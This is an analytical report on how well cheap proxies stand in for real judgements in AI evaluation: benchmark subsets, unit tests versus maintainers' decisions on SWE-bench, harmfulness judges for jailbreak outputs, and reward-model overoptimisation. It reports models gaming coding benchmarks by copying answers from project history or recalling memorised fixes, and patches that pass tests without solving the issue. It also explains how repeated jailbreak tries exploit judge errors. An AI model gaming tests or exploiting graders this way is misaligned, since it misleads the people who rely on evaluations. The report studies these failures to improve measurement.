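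The result is encouraging, but five full benchmark scores contain far more information than 50 answers, and the set of source models extended up to each release. The median also hides the worst misses, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose it partly because a few large errors would have dominated the mean. Many of the scores came from the models' own developers, and differences in testing software alone can move a score by more than five points.

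Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted a curve for each of six benchmarks showing the score that 98% of models should not exceed, given the amount of computation used in their initial training. They fitted the curves on models from one period and checked them on models from the next, using only amounts of computation that occurred in both. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. That tolerance is wide, because at 96% twice as many models exceed the curve as intended.

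On difficult competition mathematics, too many new models exceeded the curve. In a separate fit by model size, the estimated ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Developers had found better ways to train models of the same size, and neither size nor computation measures that improvement. The ceiling also rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks, so a calibration that is accurate for the next few months can still be far off after a few years.

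A sudden change in training methods is harder to allow for. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studies benchmarks on which the best models answer almost every question correctly, so scores no longer separate them. An LLM judge compares how two models reached correct answers, and the researchers use these comparisons to predict ability on harder questions. They calibrated the predictions on seven or eight models from one half-year and tested them on eight from the next. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was about a fifth that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous group.

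In mathematics and science, where the researchers could go back to early 2024, the method failed to beat this weak baseline in four of ten tests. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out their working at length before they answer.

### Small training runs that choose data for large ones

Developers also use small training runs to decide which sources of text to mix for a large model, how strictly to filter them and how much repeated text to remove. They commonly train a small model on each candidate dataset and choose the dataset that gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text held back from training. The small model's loss is the proxy, and the large model's loss is the reference judgement. The method works even if the two losses differ greatly, as long as they rank the datasets in the same order.

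To keep the comparison fair, researchers usually train every small model with identical settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this makes the comparison misleading, because the team that trains the large model will tune its settings to the chosen dataset. The ranking of the datasets depended most on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on the public dataset DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The original gave better results at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order.

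They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here η is the learning rate, a is how well a step that fits the training data also improves predictions on the held-back text, and b is how quickly that benefit wears off as the step gets longer. In an invented example, dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07. The hidden variable is how each dataset interacts with the learning rate, and one run per dataset at a fixed rate can't reveal it.

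Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, or about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for language models, so that the first term dominates. The one-step formula explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't show that the ranking at a very low rate is the right one. With the best learning rate for each dataset, the largest possible reduction in one step is a²/(2b), which is 0.05 for A and 0.16 for B. B is better by that measure, but A would rank first at the very low rate.

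The case for the proposal therefore depends on a theorem and experiments. The theorem covers random-feature models, a simplified kind of neural network. It shows that a sufficiently wide network, trained at a sufficiently low learning rate, will very probably rank two datasets the same way as an infinitely wide one. Wang and colleagues use the infinitely wide network as a stand-in for a large, well-tuned model.

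The experiments used 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, quality filtering and removal of repeated text. The researchers tuned the larger models separately for each dataset and compared the resulting ranking with those from three small models of 70 to 125 million parameters. The rank correlations were below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rates and above 0.92 when they used the lower ones. A team that fully tested only the few datasets ranked highest at the usual rates could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best dataset's, while the lower rates kept this gap consistently small.

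Tuning every large model brought the study to more than 20,000 training runs and limited how large those models could be. The biggest had one billion parameters, about eight times as many as the 125-million-parameter proxies, so the experiments don't show whether the order would hold across a much larger jump in size. Every run also went through its data only once, so a small, carefully filtered dataset might come first in these tests but lose its lead in a longer run that has to repeat it many times.

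## Unit tests and the maintainers who review the code

A full benchmark score serves as the reference judgement for a short test, but it is itself a proxy for how useful a model's work would be. Researchers can measure the gap between score and usefulness in software, because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide which code to accept. A contributor proposes a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's files. A maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or asks for changes. That decision is the reference judgement here, and it takes an experienced developer's time. The proxy is a set of unit tests, small programs that run parts of the code and check the results.

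SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), is a benchmark of 500 problems that uses such tests. Each problem comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch has to pass two kinds of tests. Some fail on the old code and pass with the original human fix. Others pass both before and after that fix, and check that the patch doesn't break anything unrelated.

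To choose the 500 problems, OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team had 93 developers screen 1,699 candidates, with three developers on each. They discarded 68.3%, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests might fail valid solutions. The developers rated every problem for tests that were too strict, but they had only a free-text comment for reporting tests that were too easy to pass.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

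In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of the tests with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged.

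METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered the human fix. Hiding the author matters because reviewers may judge AI-written and human-written patches differently. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, patches that had passed automated checks. For patches that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated the difference.

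For its main results, METR used only reviews of patches that had passed the tests, and counted every patch that failed as rejected. Averaged over the five models, the success rate based on the maintainers' decisions was 34.9 percentage points lower than the rate based on the tests (standard error 2.2).

### The human patches as a baseline

Part of that gap comes from the maintainers' inconsistency. They accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. After the adjustment, the gap is 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

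The averages behind these gaps follow from two equations. If A is the average share of issues on which a model passes the tests and M is the share on which the maintainers accept its patch, then

A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2

This gives an A of about 58% and an M of about 23%, so the maintainers accepted about 39% of the model patches that passed the tests, which is 58% of the rate for human patches. METR says that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, but on these averages the figure is nearer 42%.

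The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. In either case the tests overstate the models' success, but the size of the gap is less certain than a standard error of 2.7 suggests.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 39% means that (0.39 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 50% of the test-passing patches are good, compared with 58% under METR's assumption, so the adjustment would overstate the share of good patches. It would understate that share if maintainers recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason.

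Many of the rejected human patches were nearly good enough. Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. If a score of 80% or more counts as success, the raw gap is 23.8 points, or about 18 after dividing by the new baseline of 85%.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the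 Claude models.

Unit tests should catch patches that don't work, even though they aren't meant to measure style. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the tests miss such patches in *SWE-ABS*. They used language models to write extra tests for code that the original tests had left unchecked. They then generated deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the benchmark's 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. One issue required a program to supply a database password as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of password.

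If the same share applied to METR's patches, weak tests would account for nearly half of the 42% shortfall. But stronger tests can be too strict. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked the labels from these tests for 90 patches to Django, a web framework, and changed 11 of the labels. For 32 of the 55 patches that they still counted as wrong, the failing test checks behaviour that the issue may not require.

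### Does the gap move?

Users of the benchmark could subtract the gap if it were constant. The obvious candidate for a hidden variable is who wrote the patch, since developers wrote the tests to check one particular human fix. Maintainers accept 68% of the human patches that pass the tests, compared with 39% of the model patches that pass.

However, the human patches had already passed review, often after revision, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR warns that the study did not compare humans and AI under equal conditions, and suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It does not claim that the models can't write code that maintainers would merge. A human's first draft that happened to pass the tests might do no better than a model's. The hidden variable could therefore be whether anyone had revised the patch in response to criticism, and the study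 can't separate this from authorship.

The evidence that the gap grows with newer models is weak. The adjusted gap widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only the models that led the field at their release, the estimate was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with the gap staying the same or shrinking.

Even if the gap did grow by 9.6 points a year, the relation between test results and maintainers' decisions may not have changed. The oldest model's patches passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and the newest model's on 63, a rise of about 35 points in 15 months. If the adjusted acceptance rate for test-passing patches stayed at 58%, the gap would widen by 42% of that rise, or about 12 points a year. A calibration that multiplied the pass rate by a constant would then transfer to new models, while one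 that subtracted a constant would not.

The gap seems to differ between models, however. METR converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model, oldest first | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
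| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but is level with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because METR had to extrapolate from benchmark tasks that cover a narrow range of lengths. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, plays down gaps of this size, arguing that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast. At that pace, Claude Sonnet 4.5's sixfold gap would close in 8 to 16 months, provided that models improve as quickly by the maintainers' decisions as by the tests.

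The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference could come from the project or the maintainer. Either way, a correction estimated on one project could be badly wrong for another.

A gap that varies can also change a ranking. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the four highest-scoring agents lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points. The leader lost the most, falling from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

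### Tests that reject correct code

Unit tests can also fail a patch that works. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. The tests had failed a valid patch on only one issue. METR had not chosen these patches at random, and even in a random sample, 1 in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. A rate that high would cut the adjusted gap to about 12 points.

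OpenAI looked for such errors where they were most likely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the issue did not specify. One set of tests called a function named get_annotation, so a working patch that used any other name failed.
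- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention. One human fix had resolved three issues at once, and the model saw the description of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These shares apply only to the audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. The audit selected problems that models failed, and models usually fail a problem whose tests reject correct answers, so the sample contains a disproportionate number of flawed problems. The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 may contain flaws too. The audit would also miss problems whose tests are too easy, because models tend to solve them. METR's main sample has the reverse bias, since it contains only patches that passed. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark, once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low,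 but now labels it flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

A model can still pass an overly strict test if its training data included the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the Django version that introduced it. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Exposure to the benchmark is another hidden variable, since if two models are equally capable, the one that has memorized more fixes will score higher.

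OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, based partly on models' attempts. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. The flagged tasks were not a random sample either, and the percentages are calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound.

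The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of these probably had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have passed others by remembering or copying solutions. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the answer from the project's history.

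VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark, drew a random sample of 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these are shares of the wrong patches and of the correct patches, a model that is right on 60% of tasks would pass 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.085 = 49% of them, so the tests would understate its ability to write working code. They could still overstate how often a maintainer would merge its patches, because maintainers also reject working code that is badly written.

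### Later models and other substitutes for a maintainer

The newest model in METR's data dates from September 2025. Studies of later models find similar gaps, but they compare other proxies with other references, so they don't extend METR's trend. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University experiment on 112 security bugs. Many benchmarks count such a bug as fixed if the input that crashed the program no longer does. The newest of three generations of Claude stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' own tests only about 61% of the time. In *SecProbe* (2026), another security benchmark, an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete, but the true number may be higher because the expert saw only patches on which two language-model ratings differed widely.

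Some developers have tried to build the maintainer's standards into the proxy. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, with tests and written criteria for what they would merge. One task asks for a single function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The result looks the same today, but a later change to the function could send the lines to different places.

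Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A language model applies the criteria for code quality, so the score is still a proxy for the maintainers' decisions. Lu and colleagues give no scores for human patches, which makes a model's score hard to interpret, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of merged human work.

An AI reviewer is an even cheaper substitute. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the 90 Django patches, all of which had passed the original tests. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests. At low effort, they accepted 65 to 78% of the patches labelled wrong, and at high effort they still accepted 45 to 51%. An exploratory analysis also linked the largest model's recall of the official fix to its acceptance of wrong patches. Exposure to the benchmark may therefore affect the reviewer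 as well as the model that writes the code.

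## Harmfulness judges applied to outputs of adversarial prompts

AI graders also determine the results of many safety tests. A tester sends a language model requests it should refuse, such as a request for malicious software. Often these are adversarial prompts, which people or programs have altered to get past the model's refusals. The tester reports the attack success rate, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. The reference judgement is a person's verdict on each answer, but some attacks generate as many as 10,000 answers to one request, too many for people to read. The proxy is the verdict of a harmfulness judge, either a purpose-built classifier or a general chat model with grading instructions.

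### Validation on a fixed set of answers

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of answers. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) compared judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers from the validation set of HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it flagged 0.974/0.835 = 1.17 times as many answers as were harmful. Calibration could correct this overcount as long as the ratio stayed the same. Chat-model judges had recalls of 0.06 to 0.65, so even the best missed about a third of the harmful answers.

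The classifier's figures are good, and other evidence also favours automated judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, which presents a tool from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that language-model judges can approach human-level agreement on open-ended text. A simple grader with a written rubric matched or beat more complex methods in several fields. The paper also lists known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the wording of the instructions.

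Validation on a fixed set can miss weaknesses in a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that changing answers without making them less harmful raised a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful answers it misses) by up to 0.24. Adversarial prompts can also change the style of a model's answers, and no validation set covers every combination of prompt and model.

### Four judges and 6,642 answers

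*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, tested judges on the output of adversarial prompts. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and gave them to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five types of attack: direct prompting (as a baseline), GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N.

People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The scale measures compliance, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers, and paid labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled the rest. A check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful.

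*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also notes that the number of answers falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. If so, scores 1 and 2 together must account for at least two-fifths of the answers, so the harmless share can't be 22%. One passage gives the total as 6,442, but the counts add up to 6,642, which is also the total in the abstract on the ICML conference website.

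The researchers compared the four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 answers, selected so that each pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Guessing would therefore be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a caption.

The judges' accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. When the models were prompted directly, the HarmBench classifier judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and 58% of Gemma-27B's. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was 0.64 under GCG but only 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE. Guessing gives 0.5, so moving the threshold at which JailJudge flags an answer would not have helped much. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder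 to judge. Accuracy also varied with the subject, such as harassment, cybercrime or misinformation, and differed significantly between individual requests.

### A test set built from another judge's flags

The labellers saw only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Most adversarial prompts fail, so a random sample would have used up the labelling budget mainly on plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the filter affects every accuracy figure in the study.

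StrongREJECT flagged every answer in the balanced set as harmful, including the harmless half, so it would score exactly 50% on that set. Any judge that always agreed with it would get the same score, however accurate the two might be in ordinary use.

A judge can be much less accurate on the answers a filter flags than on an attack's full output. In an invented example, an attack produces 500 harmful and 9,500 harmless answers, and the filter wrongly flags 380 of the harmless ones. A second judge wrongly flags 475 harmless answers (5%), including 228 of the filter's 380, because it shares many of the filter's weaknesses. It catches 80% of harmful answers, whether or not the filter flagged them. With equal weight on harmful and harmless answers, its accuracy on the full output is (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 87.5%. On the filtered set, it classifies only 40% of the harmless answers correctly, so its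 accuracy falls to (0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 60%.

The study found evidence that judges share weaknesses. When the other judges had all misjudged an answer, three of the four were right only 17 to 30% of the time, compared with 51 to 59% overall. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Judges could therefore average 57% accuracy on this set and still be much more accurate on an attack's full output, so the paper's claim that they do little better than a coin flip in adversarial safety evaluations is too broad.

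The labellers saw only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so their labels can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers any judge misses. That would require labelling a random sample of unflagged answers. If many of those are harmful, the true attack success rate could be higher than the reported one.

The filter also weakens the finding that the labelled answers did not become more harmful as the attacks progressed. The researchers suggest, based on this finding, that the attacks may be exploiting noise in the judges. But the filter had removed most refusals, which they acknowledge probably raised the harmfulness of the earliest labelled answers. An attack could have made harmful answers much more frequent without changing the average harmfulness of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged.

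StrongREJECT's precision is low even allowing for these objections. People labelled some of the answers it flagged and judged only about 22% of them harmful. If they mislabelled 5% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones, the true share would be slightly below 20%. The figure pools attacks and models in the proportions the researchers labelled, so it isn't the precision for any particular attack. Still, a tester who relied on StrongREJECT alone would have been wrong about most of these answers. Adding one of the four other judges as a second check would have helped little, because they were poor at separating its correct flags from its mistakes.

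### A rare error over a thousand tries

Many attacks try the same request repeatedly, and testers usually count a success if the judge flags any of the answers. This turns a rare error into a common one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 200, and the model under test never gives a harmful answer. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one false hit in N tries is

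1 − (1 − 1/200)ᴺ

| Tries per request | Probability of at least one false hit | Expected number of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50 |

A validation study with one answer per request would correctly find that the judge recognises 99.5% of harmless answers. But with 1,000 tries per request, a perfectly safe model would have a reported attack success rate of about 99%.

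Real tries are not fully independent, since a judge may make its mistakes mainly on certain requests. If it wrongly flags 1 answer in 20 on a tenth of the requests and none on the others, its overall rate is still 1 in 200, but a thousand tries per request would produce false hits on only about 10% of requests. At that overall rate, the share of requests with a false hit reaches its maximum of 99.3% only when the judge has the same error rate on every request.

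Here the hidden variable is how an answer was selected. Answers are included in a validation set regardless of whether the judge will misread them, but a search over 1,000 tries selects an answer because the judge flagged it as harmful. In the study, Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 tries per request. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts during its search, which can favour the judge's mistakes even more directly.

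Precision also falls as models become safer, because harmful answers become rarer while the judge still flags some harmless ones by mistake. If a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 0.5% of harmless ones, about 95% of its flags are correct when one answer in ten is harmful, but only about 15% are correct when one in a thousand is.

Randomness in the judge also makes its verdicts less reliable. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute that leaves the judge's randomness at its default setting. Answers near the pass mark passed in one run and failed in another. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, criticised researchers for comparing single-try attacks with many-try attacks and for not checking the answers by hand.

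### Selection against a reward model

Training a language model can involve the same kind of selection. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An attacker who searches many answers for one that a harmfulness judge flags does much the same thing.

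Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as answers are selected more strongly for their score from a proxy reward model. Having people rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reference. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured the gold scores of those answers.

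At first both scores rose. As selection continued, the proxy's score kept rising but the gold score peaked and then fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation. They measured the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of answers from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n sampling this is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √K, the gold score followed

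R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy and its training data. The peak comes at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 tries and falls to 1.16 after 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 tries and then tested it at 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well.

Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain a fall in the gold score if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. As with a single noisy proxy in Lal, Imbens and Hull's model, a fixed fraction of any gain in the proxy's score would then be real, however strong the selection. If that fraction were half, a developer could correct for the noise by halving the gains. The gold score would always rise with the proxy's score under this model, so the observed fall means either that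 the noise has another distribution or that the relation between the two scores changes among the most extreme answers. The second possibility is a failure of transfer, and an ordinary validation set would contain few of the answers that reveal it.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion and learn from up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score over the original model grew roughly in proportion to

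√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far selection may move the model. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further selection brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. More data raises that limit very slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter.

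In both studies the reference is itself a model, so neither measures the gold model's errors about people's preferences. In other recent work that Aouad and colleagues review, the rise and fall also appears in training methods without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or deliberately scoring uncertain answers low, can reduce the damage. Combining judges did not work as well in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where the judges shared many errors and their average scores still had no clear correlation with human ratings.

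### Correcting the success rate

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. This can reverse the order of two attacks. If one has a reported rate of 90% and the judge's precision on it is 0.2, while the other has a rate of 50% and a precision of 0.6, the corrected rates are 18% and 30%. In the study's own example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction. On Gemma-3-1B, the corrected rate was also significantly lower than the reported rate for several attacks.

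Multiplying by the judge's precision treats each successful request as if the judge had flagged only one answer. Best-of-N can produce many flagged answers per request, and the attack succeeds if any of them is harmful. If the judge's errors are independent and its precision is 0.2, the probability that at least one of ten flagged answers is harmful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The correction would give 20%. Best-of-N's fall to last place therefore shows that a typical flagged answer was probably harmless, but the attack may still have succeeded often.

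Multiplying by precision also doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge misses. Yang Gao recommends reporting precision-corrected rates too, but the chat-model judges in his comparison mostly err by missing harmful answers. If a judge has a recall of 0.65 and all its flags are correct, the true number of harmful answers is 1.5 times the number it flagged. Multiplying by precision can't correct this undercount because it can only lower the count. Correcting for recall as well would require labels for some unflagged answers.

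A tester also has to measure precision again whenever the attack, the tested model or the share of harmful answers changes. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that reported success rates depend on which evaluator scores the answers. It proposes verifying evaluators' verdicts to estimate their reliability and correct the results.

Another proposal is to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. At the study's overall precision of 22%, and again assuming independent errors, five flagged answers have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful answer, and ten have a 92% chance. But requiring five flags doesn't solve the problem of repeated tries. In the earlier example, where the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 200, a model that gives only harmless answers would still collect at least five flags in 1,000 tries about 56% of the time. The tester still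 has to account for the number of tries or have a person read the flagged answers.

The researchers also offer ReliableBench, a subset of 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges did best. The judges' average accuracy on these is still only 70%. The true improvement may be smaller, because the researchers ranked the requests by the judges' accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same data, so some requests will have looked easy by chance.

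The subset also narrows the test. The paper warns that safety evaluations may favour kinds of harm that judges recognise easily, and suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence. Dropping the hardest requests strengthens that bias. If a developer halved the harmful answers on the 41 remaining requests without changing the model's behaviour on the other 59, the score would improve as much as if the model had become safer on all 100.

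## One judge calibration reused across several models

Measuring a judge's errors separately for every model multiplies the cost of labelling. Comparing ten models with 200 expert verdicts on each takes 2,000 verdicts, and every new version of a model adds another 200. It would be cheaper to label 200 answers once, work out how often the judge errs, and apply the same correction to every later model. Often people have already graded an earlier model's answers but not yet the new one's.

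### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

The standard correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to estimate the share of a population that has a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes. Here the judge replaces the test, and correct answers replace cases of the disease. Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate p is

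p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = Jθ + (1 − q₀)

where J is Youden's J, q₁ + q₀ − 1. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

Each extra point of true accuracy raises the pass rate by only J points, so the correction divides by J. If J is zero, the pass rate is the same for every θ and no correction can recover the accuracy.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, recommends this correction because it can stay accurate when the share of correct answers changes. The correction assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so that q₁ and q₀ are the same for the labelled and new answers. In the polished-answers example, if the share of correct answers falls from 60% to 50% and nothing else changes, the pass rate is 0.55. The correction then gives (0.55 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 0.50, the true share,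 whereas f, the calibration fitted on the old regime, gives 0.55.

Lee and colleagues supported the claim with a simulation. They gave a judge a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, fixed the accuracy of the new answers at 50%, and varied the accuracy of 200 labelled answers from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed at about 50% on average, while the alternatives became biased. When 25% of the labelled answers are correct, a calibration like f gives an estimate of about 32%, and subtracting the average gap between judge and expert gives 40%. But the simulated judge had the same two error rates on both sets of answers, so the simulation doesn't test whether real judges do.

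The paper's tests on real data don't settle this either, because Lee and colleagues never applied one model's calibration to another. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They estimated the win rates of six models from GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, then corrected each estimate using labels from a random tenth of that model's own comparisons. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six.

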